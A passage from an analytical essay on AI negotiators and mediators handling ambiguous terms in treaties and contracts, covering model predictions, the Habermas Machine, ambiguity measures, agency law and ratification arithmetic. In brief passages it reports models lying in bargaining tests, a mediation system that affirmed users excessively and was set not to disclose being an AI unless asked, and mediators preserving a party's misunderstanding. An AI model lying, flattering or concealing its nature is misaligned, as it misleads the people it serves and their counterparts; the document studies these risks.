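Once the parties have named a model, they can ask it before signing to list events that the draft does not cover and predict what it would decide in each case. If it predicts that a state whose flow gauge breaks must pay for the repair, the states can accept this or write a different rule, or they may find that they disagree.

Accidental gaps should therefore become rarer, although some will remain because neither the parties nor the model thought of the event. If both sides have seen a prediction and still leave the term out, Arbel and Hoffman see two possible explanations. The parties may have been content with the prediction and seen no need to draft the term. Alternatively, at least one of them may have disliked the prediction but kept quiet because raising it would have endangered the deal.

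A court should treat these silences differently. If both states were content with the prediction, enforcing it gives them what they chose. If one state privately objected, some lawyers would still hold that state to the prediction, since the law already binds people to default rules they know about and don't change. Others would apply a duty of good faith or a special rule such as Ben-Shahar's.

The text alone will not show which explanation is right. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts look at which models the parties used, what the models predicted and whether anyone raised the issue during the talks. Parties who expect this may start creating evidence for a later dispute. For example, a state that dislikes a prediction could send a formal objection to protect itself, which would restart the argument that the open term was meant to avoid.

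### How a visible prediction can end the talks

A prediction can also make an open term unacceptable before anyone signs. Suppose Upstream's government can defend the treaty at home only if it expects to cut at most 16.5 million cubic metres in the drought described above. Suppose Downstream's government can do so only if it expects to cut at most 10.5 million. No explicit formula can satisfy both, because these limits add up to only 27 million, and the states have to save 28 million.

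The governments can still reach a deal with the word "equally" if each thinks a tribunal has a 60 per cent chance of adopting its own reading. Upstream then expects to cut 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 20 = 16.4 million, and Downstream expects to cut 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 = 10.4 million. Each figure is just within that government's limit.

Now suppose that the treaty names a model to interpret the clause, and both governments see its prediction and believe it:

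| Chance of each reading | Upstream expects to cut | Downstream expects to cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government 60% confident of its own reading | 16.4 million | 10.4 million | Both sign |
| Model gives 90% to equal percentages | 19.4 million | 8.6 million | Upstream refuses |
| Model gives 90% to equal volumes | 14.6 million | 13.4 million | Downstream refuses |
| Model gives 50% to each | 17 million | 11 million | Both refuse |

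The deal fails whatever the model predicts. Once the governments have the same estimate, their expected cuts must add up to 28 million, so at least one will exceed its limit. If the model predicts equal percentages, Downstream cannot save the deal by offering to cut more, because it has only 1.9 million to spare and Upstream needs 2.9 million.

The original deal worked only because at least one government was too optimistic. That optimism may be worth preserving if droughts are rare and the treaty brings other benefits every year. If a drought is likely within months, the prediction probably helps the states avoid a worse dispute later.

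The prediction could make later talks harder even if both governments sign after seeing it, much as the late fee did in the nanny example from Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart. If the model predicts equal percentages, Downstream may feel entitled to a cut of only 8 million and resent a compromise of 11 million.

### Keeping the term open when models disagree

Suppose instead that the treaty names two models, one of which favours equal volumes and the other equal percentages. If the treaty sends the question to a joint commission when the models disagree, each government can point to the model that supports it and remain optimistic about the commission's decision, so both can still sign. But if the treaty averages the two predictions, each reading gets 50 per cent and both governments refuse to sign.

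The states should not count on such a disagreement. In the test on 119 contracts, a majority of the six models agreed on all but eight. A later version of one model might also give the same answer as the other model, which would settle the drought clause without either government agreeing to a change.

It is safer to exclude the clause from the model's authority and name the body that will decide it. But the exclusion shows every reader that the governments disagree about "equally", which makes it harder for each to claim that it won. This will not matter much for some agreements. The delegates who adopted Resolution 242, for example, publicly stated their conflicting readings the same day.

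An exclusion also cannot stop either government from asking a model privately. Suppose only Downstream asks, and learns that a tribunal would probably choose equal percentages. Downstream then has good reason not to tell Upstream, which signs believing that its own reading will probably win.

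## What an AI negotiator or mediator must tell people about an unclear term

A government that has privately learned how a tribunal would read a term may keep quiet about it. A mediator's position is more awkward, because both sides may have told it in confidence what they think the term means.

Suppose an AI mediator is helping two governments, North and South, end a border war. South's army holds 12 posts in a disputed valley, and the draft reads "South shall complete its withdrawal from the valley within 60 days." Both governments are ready to sign, but they have privately told the mediator different things about the withdrawal. North says the sentence means all 12 posts, while South says it will leave eight and keep the four on the ridge.

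### Four things the mediator could do

The mediator could say nothing. This keeps both sides' confidences and saves the deal. Both governments have lawyers who can read the draft, and North may gain more from eight empty posts than from a failed negotiation. But North might send its own troops home in return for a promise that South never meant to make.

The mediator could warn both sides that the term is unclear, but the wording matters. With only two parties, saying "you two read this word differently" would reveal almost everything, because North knows that it means all 12 posts and would infer that South means fewer. Saying "the draft does not list the posts" would reveal much less, especially if the mediator attaches a similar note to every term with two plausible readings, whatever it has heard in private. North can then decide whether to ask South about the ridge.

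The mediator could reveal both readings. The governments would then decide with the same knowledge, and North could not complain later that the mediator had knowingly let it sign a term the other side read differently. But the talks might end, and a government whose secret the mediator has passed on will probably not confide in it again.

Finally, it could redraft the clause so that South leaves eight named posts within 60 days and the two governments negotiate over the other four. South's officers would know which posts to leave, and the text would show that the other four were unsettled. But leaders who could have defended "withdrawal" at home may be unable to defend this version. It would also reveal South's plan, since nobody would single out those four posts by chance. It would be safer to first ask each government to list the posts it thinks the clause covers.

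### Shared openness and one-sided misunderstanding

The right choice depends largely on what each government knows about the other's reading of the term. If both know that their readings differ and sign anyway, as the delegates did with Resolution 242, neither is deceiving the other. If neither knows, they have made a mistake that they will discover within 60 days. If South knows what North expects and North is unaware that their readings differ, South is exploiting a misunderstanding.

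Contract law separates these situations too. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer said it had meant the October ship and refused the cotton from the December one. The court ruled for the buyer and gave almost no reasons. Lawyers usually cite the case for the rule that there is no contract if the parties innocently attach different meanings to an essential term.

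The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, sets out a fuller rule in sections 20 and 201. If the valley clause were part of an ordinary contract, the result would depend on who knew what:

| | South does not know North's reading | South knows North's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **North does not know South's reading** | Neither reading binds the other side | South must leave all 12 posts |
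| **North knows South's reading** | South must leave only eight | Neither reading binds the other side |

This assumes that neither side had reason to know more than it knew. If neither knew the other's reading but only one had reason to know it, the other side's reading prevails.

A mediator that privately told South about North's reading could therefore leave South worse off, because South could no longer claim an innocent misunderstanding. Two companies that knowingly sign an ambiguous essential term also risk a court finding that they have no contract. They would do better to state that they are leaving the point open and name someone to settle it.

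Under section 161 of the Restatement, silence can also count as a false statement when one party knows that speaking up would correct the other's mistake about what a written agreement contains or does. The rule applies to the parties, so it is more relevant to an AI negotiator than to a mediator.

Treaties follow different rules. A tribunal starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, so it could hold a government to a reading that the government never accepted.

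### What a mediator may repeat

Human mediators usually promise to keep private conversations confidential. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid mediators from passing on anything said in a private session, "directly or indirectly", without the consent of the person who said it. The standards also forbid mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact.

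Under these standards, the mediator may keep South's plan for the ridge confidential, but it may not assure North that South will leave the whole valley. It can ask South for permission to raise the subject. If South refuses and the mediator believes South is misleading North, it can stop promoting the draft or withdraw. Withdrawing may alarm North, which is another reason to point out unclear terms routinely from the start.

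An AI mediator should explain its policy before the first private session. It could promise to keep confidences, to point out every term that it thinks has two readings, and not to recommend a draft if it knows that one side misunderstands the text and the other is taking advantage of the mistake. But South may then say nothing about the ridge. A party could also invent a reading to win a concession, so the mediator should not treat private statements as proof of what anyone believes.

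### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, also works from private submissions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The process has five steps:

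1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see.
5. The participants rank these statements and write private critiques of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised versions.

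The best-known result comes from a smaller experiment with 439 people in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus by writing the statement the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

In other groups, the process also brought people's views closer together. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in one set of experiments. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

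### Whether endorsement rewards vague wording

A system that looks for statements people will endorse might learn to write vague ones, depending partly on the voting rule. Suppose that in a group of five, two members want full withdrawal, two want partial withdrawal, and one is undecided and prefers plain "withdrawal". The first four each rank their own explicit version first and "withdrawal" second. "Withdrawal" then beats either explicit version by three votes to two. If the fifth member also wants full withdrawal, "full withdrawal" beats "withdrawal" by three to two. But if everyone has to accept the text, as with a treaty, only "withdrawal" can pass in either group.

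The experiments provide little evidence that vagueness explains why participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements, and the outsiders found the machine's clearer and more informative than those by human mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. However, readers can all find a statement clear and still interpret it differently.

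Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a test for such differences. They ask a varied set of raters whether a text permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases. For each case, the score is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average judgment, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted). Suppose that ten raters consider whether "withdrawal" permits South to keep the ridge posts. If five say yes and five say no, the score is 1. If only one says yes, it is 0.36, and if they all agree, it is 0. The text's overall score is the average across the cases.

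The score is also 1 if every rater is undecided and answers 0.5. Dong and colleagues call both results ambiguity, but they can calculate how much of a score comes from raters who cannot decide and how much from raters who disagree. A mediator could use this to see whether people find a word hard to apply or confidently apply it in opposite ways.

They applied the test to statements from the Habermas Machine, using language models as raters. In groups that started out divided, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity did not seem to win over opponents. More ambiguous statements also did not receive significantly broader support in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria on the online platform Pol.is.

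This is evidence against the idea that unclear wording generally helps people agree, but a carefully chosen word might still rescue a treaty. The participants were giving opinions and did not have to defend a concession to voters. The results are also correlations, and the simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. On 20 university speech policies, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity worked much worse, so a mediator should test a draft on concrete cases before deciding that a term is clear.

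*HABERMOLT* (2026) found a tension between broad appeal and practical detail. Low, Duys and colleagues ran a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two other models judge the results. The table shows the platform's usual method, in which agents write and rank the statements, and a single model told to be specific. The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-5.4 mini and the second from Claude Haiku 4.5.

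| Method | How often it represented users better than a baseline statement | How ready it was to act on (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The judges' ratings showed a trade-off in the same direction but of different sizes. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the specific statements as representing people almost as well as the others, while GPT-5.4 mini rated them as representing people far less often than the others. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and no human rated the statements.

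These findings are compatible with Dong and colleagues' findings because a statement can be general without being ambiguous. For example, "South must leave every post in the valley" is clear about the ridge, although it sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to check compliance.

Empty wording may be more likely in larger groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that seeking endorsement from many people at once might produce short, bland statements. One remedy is to score clarity separately from support, as the scoring guide does in *Agora* (2026), a study of an AI tool for teaching people to find consensus. The guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that could be popular but of low quality.

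### Stating the disagreement

Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is concerned that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusiveness and its implicit idea of rationality. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, part of Volpe's argument is that Habermas did not think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system gives people a secondary role.

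One reply is that the machine's revised statements take account of dissent. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements. Participants may also endorse a statement as the fair result of a good process without sharing every view in it. But neither point shows that they understood the statement in the same way.

A better way for a mediator to handle an unclear term is to describe the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for later talks. Zaghouani similarly proposes that each statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and that participants be able to trace a clause back to the contributions behind it and challenge it if it misrepresents them.

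Reporting a disagreement works well for a citizens' group. Five people who disagree about the minimum wage lose little when a statement says so, and readers cannot tell who held which view. In a negotiation between two governments, such a statement would show each what the other thinks and remove the ambiguity that let both leaders claim success. The mediator should therefore offer to write one and let the parties decide whether to publish it, keep it between themselves or do without it.

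### Finding out what people mean before they meet

Many human mediators hold private preparatory sessions, where an unclear term may first come up. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system that conducts these sessions. One GPT-4o module talks to the person about preferences, priorities and the other side's point of view. A second estimates the person's priorities and attitudes, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

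In a test of the system, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the system for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups. The system estimated people's preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the professionals. Neither kind of session made participants feel significantly better prepared to understand the other side.

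The system agreed with people too much. About 37 per cent of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators' messages. On average, people who talked to the system came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to see them as less important. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. In a second study, with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 17 per cent, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. Both studies were small, and none of the students went on to negotiate.

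An AI system that interviews roommates separately and questions their vague answers is likely to learn what each one means by "quiet hours". One may mean no loud music after ten, and another may mean no visitors. The system cannot detect this mismatch because each session covers only one person, but a human mediator who reads the reports from all the sessions can. So before each session ends, the system should show the person their report and ask which parts the mediator may share.

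People should also know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine. Bergen and Kraus instructed their system to introduce itself as the person's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless asked directly. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, knew that an algorithm had written the statements. People might tell a machine more or less than they would tell a person, and a mediator that depends on trust has good reason to let them decide how much to say knowing that it is an AI.

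### When the AI works for one side

An AI negotiator has no duty to balance the two sides, but what it learns may affect its principal's legal position. Suppose a company's AI negotiator infers from the other side's messages that the other side reads "exclusive supply" more broadly than the company does. If the company is legally treated as knowing what its AI inferred, the other side's reading may bind the company.

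Under agency law, a principal generally counts as knowing what its agent knows if the information is relevant to the agent's duties. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that an AI system is not a legal agent. Mik (2026) sets out the reasoning in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses. An AI system is not a person and has no assets, so DeMott regards it as an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys.

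A company cannot escape responsibility this way. If the AI is just a tool, its messages are the company's own, much like emails. Mik cites a Canadian case in which a tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. *The Phantom Agent* reaches a similar result by instead treating AI systems as agents without personhood whose conduct the law can attribute to the people behind them.

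It is harder to decide what the company knows. DeMott suggests that treating a user as knowing what its AI knows could simplify lawsuits. Mik urges caution because the rule was made for human memory and it is difficult to extract "knowledge" from a neural network. That objection is weaker when the AI has written "they seem to think this covers spare parts" in its notes. Even if a court did not treat the company as knowing this, it might well decide that the company had reason to know it.

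An AI negotiator should therefore tell its principal about a suspected misunderstanding before anyone signs, not just record it in an activity log. On the HABERMOLT platform, only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one, although the platform emailed users weekly to ask them to review their agents' actions. The agent should stop and ask the principal whether to clarify the term, leave it open with the other side's knowledge, or give it up.

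### What honesty rules allow

Developers publish honesty rules for their models, but these mostly cover the models' own statements. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also discourages deliberate vagueness but lets Claude openly decline to answer. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

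A treaty clause is the parties' text, so a model that drafts "withdrawal" for two governments is not deceiving either of them if both know the word can be read in more than one way. But it is deceiving one government if it knows that government has misunderstood the word and chooses it so that the misunderstanding continues.

Both governments are the mediator's users, so a duty to inform one may conflict with a promise to the other. The mediator can avoid lying by being open about what it won't disclose. If North asks whether South will leave the ridge, the mediator can reply that it does not repeat what anyone says in private, that the draft does not list the posts, and that North should ask South. It should give the same kind of answer when it has nothing to hide, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that it is hiding something.

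South's own AI negotiator may push for the word "withdrawal" and decline to discuss the ridge. But if North writes, "We are glad that you are leaving the ridge," the negotiator should not reply, "We look forward to signing." It could instead say that the draft does not settle which posts South will leave. In an ordinary contract, saying so would also help protect South from being held to North's reading.

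Published rules do not guarantee this behaviour. In the bargaining tests by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, models from several leading developers often lied. A company that uses an AI negotiator should test it with a counterpart who states a mistaken reading of a term, and check whether the AI corrects it.

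## Whether demands for explicit terms break agreements among many parties

A treaty among ten governments can hide dozens of disagreements, whereas an unclear term between two governments hides only one. Each government also has to defend the text to its own parliament and voters. If AI agents demanded a single meaning for every term, such treaties might become much harder to sign and keep.

### The argument step by step

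This worry combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some agreements exist only because each party can describe an unclear term differently at home | Case studies, mostly of agreements between two sides |
| AI agents will insist on one reading or expose the different readings | Conjecture |
| Explicit terms lead fewer parties to join | Large studies of treaties, with mixed results |
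| AI cannot make up for the lost deals by finding better ones | Conjecture, and so is the opposite claim |
| Existing agreements will break down once agents start to check them | Conjecture |

### The arithmetic for many parties

Suppose ten parties must all accept an explicit term, and each accepts independently with probability 0.9. If they leave the term open instead, everyone signs, but each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a dispute over it. Ten parties form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60 per cent.

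| Parties | Chance that all accept the explicit term | Pairs | Chance of a dispute over the open term | The open term is better if a dispute costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 1 | 2% | 9.5 times the deal's value |
| 5 | 59% | 10 | 18% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 35% | 45 | 60% | 1.09 times |
| 20 | 12% | 190 | 98% | 0.90 times |

The last column excludes drafting costs and includes only one dispute. With ten parties, the explicit term is worth 0.35V and the open term V − 0.60D, where V is the value of the deal and D the cost of a dispute. The open term is therefore better if D is less than about 1.09V.

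Adding parties makes an explicit term harder to agree on and an open term riskier. The risk grows faster than the difficulty, because the number of pairs who could read the term differently grows faster than the number of parties. The difficulty of getting a large group to agree is therefore not enough to justify an open term.

The open term's advantage depends on how far a dispute spreads. If a quarrel between any two of the ten parties destroys the whole deal, D equals V and the open term is only slightly better, at 0.40V against 0.35V. If only those two lose their shares, D is about 0.2V and the open term is much better, even after counting every dispute.

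Many treaties can also go ahead without every party. If the ten-party deal needs only eight members, the chance that enough of them accept the explicit term rises from 35 to 93 per cent. The deal will be worth less if some parties stay out, particularly if they are the two largest states.

### When the parties' decisions are linked

Parties seldom decide independently. Suppose each party accepts the explicit term with probability 0.99 in the half of negotiations where the political mood is good, and with probability 0.81 in the other half. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten accept rises from 35 to 51 per cent. The open term is then better only if the loss from a dispute is less than about 0.82 times the deal's value.

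Opposed interests have the reverse effect. Suppose any explicit formula will make exactly one of the ten parties worse off, and each party is equally likely to be the loser. Each party still accepts nine times out of ten, but one always refuses. Formulas for dividing water or money can come close to this, and negotiators are also most tempted to leave these terms vague.

Disputes can be linked too. If the same drought would cause a dispute between each of the 45 pairs, and such a drought has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance of any dispute is 2 per cent instead of 60, but all 45 disputes would happen at once.

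Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, studied the decisions of about 160 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. A country was more likely to ratify a treaty (formally bind itself to it) when more countries had already done so, both worldwide and in its own region. Some of this pattern may exist only because certain treaties appeal to all countries.

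AI could strengthen these links. If several governments ask the same model to assess a draft, they may all receive the same advice. That would help a draft the model rates highly and defeat one it misjudges.

### Domestic audiences

A government that signs a treaty often needs its parliament's approval to ratify it. Spilker and Koubi found that requiring a simple majority made no clear difference to ratification, but requiring a larger majority made it less likely. A treaty among ten countries may have to pass ten such votes. Unclear wording can help it pass if opponents in different countries object to different readings.

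Explicit terms give these opponents better information. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that precise obligations make it easier to see who gains and who loses, which can cause conflict between countries. Lobbyists can use the same information. *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, by Cole, Lake and Zissimos, presents a model in which supporters and opponents lobby over ratification in each country, and how hard they lobby depends on whether they expect other countries to ratify. A clear term that angers one country's farmers could therefore affect votes in other countries.

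The water treaty between Israel and Jordan is good evidence that unclear terms can defuse domestic opposition, but it had only two parties. Resolution 242 involved many governments, and it still passed even though they stated their different readings in public. However, most of the governments that voted for it did not have to withdraw from anything. A government that has to give up land or water may find it much harder to survive if it turns out that its neighbours read the text differently.

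AI could make that discovery easier even if no government used it to negotiate. An opposition party could use a language model to translate and compare what ten governments told their own parliaments. Journalists could always do this for a few countries, but comparing every clause in ten languages used to take a large staff.

### Groups in which only some parties use AI

There is little evidence that AI agents will insist on one reading unless told to. As with limits on payments, the demand is more likely to come from their principals' instructions.

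When everyone has to agree, a few cautious principals can still hold up the agreement. If each of ten governments independently has a 10 per cent chance of telling its agent to reject unclear terms, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. The other governments could ask that government's officials to override the agent, and officials who want the treaty will probably agree. But a company that lets its agent sign routine contracts without supervision may never learn that the agent rejected one over unclear terms.

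The parties that want explicit terms could also agree on them among themselves. Suppose three of the ten sign an annex that defines the disputed word for dealings between them. The annex can keep the larger treaty from collapsing, but it settles the meaning for only 3 of the 45 pairs, so the chance of a dispute falls from 60 to 57 per cent.

It could also put the other seven at a disadvantage. The three may have used their agents to work out which reading benefits them, while the others signed without comparing the readings. Giving every delegation the same analysis of the draft would reduce this advantage.

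### Kassab's model of precision and participation

Kassab (2020) modelled how precise wording affects environmental treaties in *Agree to Disagree?*. In the model, negotiators agree on a common standard for reducing pollution and decide how precisely to word it. Each government then chooses a policy, and its country decides whether to ratify. A government that falls short of a precise standard damages its reputation, but almost any policy is compatible with a completely vague one.

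Countries differ in their institutional capacity, which is how much they achieve with a given effort. A country of average capacity that ratifies the treaty will choose

effort = (1 − γ) × own best effort + γ × group's best effort

Here γ = ar/(1 + ar), where a is the precision of the treaty, from 0 to 1, and r is how much the government cares about its international reputation relative to how much it cares about its voters. Suppose the country would make an effort of 1 by itself, but an effort of 5 would be best for the members as a group. If more precise wording raises γ from 1/4 to 1/2, the country's effort rises from 2 to 3.

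Precision also narrows the range of countries that gain from ratifying. If countries expect n members, the width of this range is proportional to √(2(n − 1)/γ), so raising γ from 1/4 to 1/2 makes it about 29 per cent narrower. When capacities are evenly spread, fewer countries ratify, but the remaining members do more.

In Kassab's data on five treaties, by contrast, vaguer treaties were less likely to attract ratifications. In *Agree to Disagree?*, a longer version of the work, Kassab and Zaki (2020) describe scoring each treaty from 0 to 2 on six criteria. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change each score 10 out of 12. The Paris Agreement scores 5, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the United Nations climate convention each score 4.

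Kassab and Zaki explain the result by arguing that countries join a treaty partly to raise the standard that others must meet. A vague treaty does little to raise that standard, so countries have less reason to join. Their extended model predicts that precision will attract members if most of the negotiating countries have high capacity, and deter them if capacities are evenly spread or mostly low.

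This is a plausible explanation, but the data are weak evidence for it. To measure the vagueness each country faced, Kassab and Zaki multiplied the treaty's score by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if it had not. The measure therefore includes ratification, the outcome it is meant to explain, so the two would be strongly related even if wording had no effect. The precision score also includes points for financial help to developing countries, which could attract members however clear the other terms are.

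The published version, *Agree to disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2025), still uses five treaties and reports that vagueness generally undermines ratification. It concludes that precision deters participation only if countries' capacities are very uneven or many countries have limited capacity. A group that includes both rich states and states with few trained officials could easily meet this condition.

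### Larger studies of ratification

Bernauer and colleagues examined 211 global environmental treaties and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. The table shows how several features were related to the number of ratifications, after controlling for the others:

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring or enforcement | No significant difference |
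| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Financial or technical help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries only | 648% more |

On these figures, a treaty with specific targets and help for all members would attract about 25 per cent more ratifications than a treaty with neither (0.70 × 1.79 ≈ 1.25). The figure for developing countries is too large to be the effect of assistance alone. Negotiators who want almost every country to join are probably more likely to offer assistance.

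The result for specific targets is also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernauer and colleagues found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

Spilker and Koubi found a clearer deterrent effect. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. A hard treaty reduced the odds that a country would ratify in a given year by almost 24 per cent. If a country had a 5 per cent chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year, its chance of joining within 20 years would be 64 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a hard one. So hard terms delay some countries' ratification rather than preventing it.

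In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa conclude that stricter treaties deter countries from joining, but they describe the evidence on treaty design as patchy. They also discuss Leinaweaver's (2012) study of 55 agreements, in which those with precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because precision made the commitments more credible.

The results may conflict partly because these studies measure how demanding a treaty is as well as how clear it is. A target of cutting emissions by 1 per cent is as precise as a target of 30 per cent, but it is much less expensive to meet and would deter few countries. To isolate the effect of clarity, a researcher would need to compare a precise duty with a vague one that costs about as much to fulfil.

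Like the studies of signed peace agreements, these studies leave out negotiations that failed because someone demanded an explicit term, which is the most important gap for this question. They also don't cover what happens after ratification, when firm wording may help, as Linos and Pegram found for human rights institutions.

### The case that AI helps many parties agree

Explicit terms may become easier to agree on if AI reduces the work of finding terms that suit everyone. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that these costs help determine how people organise firms and markets.

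Suppose an explicit drought formula for ten states would benefit nine of them by 10 each and cost the tenth 20. The tenth would refuse, although the group would gain 70. If each of the nine paid it 3, it would receive 27, and all ten states would gain 7. To find this deal, every pair of states might need to talk. If each of the 45 conversations cost 2, the search would cost 90, which is more than the 70 gained. If AI agents could hold each conversation for 0.1, the search would cost only 4.5.

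Making it easier to talk does not make the parties honest, however. The tenth state has a reason to claim it would lose 60, and each of the others has a reason to let its neighbours pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents may withhold information to get better prices. Some governments also could not publicly accept a payment without seeming to sell something that belongs to the nation.

Another approach is to give the parties different duties. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Gilligan (2004) in which ambitious terms conflict with wide membership only if every member must adopt the same policy. AI agents could help work out a separate cut in water use for each state during droughts, based on its crops and reservoirs. But explicit differences can cause resentment. Kassab and Zaki give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for the United States but not for China,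 and which the United States did not ratify.

Contingency clauses could help if the parties disagree about what will happen. A state that expects few droughts might accept a large cut that applies only in a very dry year. As the catering game showed, principals may have to tell their agents to look for such clauses.

In a large group, even a small increase in each party's chance of accepting would matter. If better terms raised that chance from 0.9 to 0.97 in a group of ten, the chance that all ten accept would rise from 35 to 74 per cent. If rigid demands lowered each party's chance to 0.8, the chance that all ten accept would fall to 11 per cent. Nobody knows which of these results AI agents would come closer to.

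Shahidi and colleagues write mainly about consumer markets, not treaties, and regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question. They warn that actions that take little effort can cause congestion, as when employers receive floods of AI-written job applications. The same could happen in a negotiation. If ten agents each proposed 20 clauses, every delegation would have 200 to consider.

The experiments described earlier do not settle the matter either. Wyse and colleagues tested points-sharing contracts that allowed a simple side payment, but their games had only two players, so nobody could leave the payment to others.

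### Auditing agreements already in force

AI agents could also unsettle agreements that people signed long before such agents existed. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to monitor compliance at very low cost, and a government could use one to check every other member's conduct against the treaty's terms each month.

This might cause many more disputes. If audits raised the chance of a dispute between each pair of parties in a ten-party agreement from 2 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one dispute would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. An agent that checked nine other members against 40 clauses would also make 360 comparisons. If it wrongly reported a breach in 2 per cent of them, each audit would produce about seven false alarms, or about 72 across ten governments with similar agents.

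When a term is vague, whether an agent reports a breach may depend entirely on how it interprets the term. Suppose the ten states promised to share water "equitably", and one government's agent takes this to mean in proportion to population. It will report a breach by any state that has always shared water in proportion to past use. In Kassab's model, enforcing the agent's reading would be like making the treaty more precise after ratification, and some governments would face a duty they would never have accepted.

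Audits can also prevent disputes. Bernauer and colleagues note that procedures for settling disputes help countries distinguish real violations from mistaken suspicions. An accurate record of river flows could do the same, for example by showing that a shortage downstream came from low rainfall rather than a neighbour's pumps.

An embarrassing audit may not cause many governments to leave an agreement. Spilker and Koubi note that countries very rarely withdraw from an environmental treaty after ratifying it. Governments are more likely to stay in and argue, or to do less than they promised. Private contracts may break more easily, since a company that finds a breach may be able to end the contract and choose another supplier.

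The effect of an audit also depends on who receives it. Officials can overlook a small breach or raise it quietly at the next meeting, but that is much harder once a newspaper has published a list of violations. An agent that audits an open term should therefore report the measurements separately and state the result under each plausible reading. Its principal can then decide whether the difference is worth a dispute.

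## A procedure for drafting open and explicit terms with AI

Officials who read an audit can more easily tell a breach from an honest difference of interpretation if the negotiators recorded which terms they left open. An AI mediator could help the negotiators make that record, and choose a wording for each term, in eight steps:

| Step | What the AI does | What people approve | How failure shows |
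|---|---|---|---|
| List the open terms | Marks unclear wording and events the draft does not cover | Each delegation confirms the list | A dispute begins over a term nobody listed |
| Find out why each is open | Asks each side privately | Each principal confirms its own reason | A side calls a gap an oversight but rejects every attempt to fill it |
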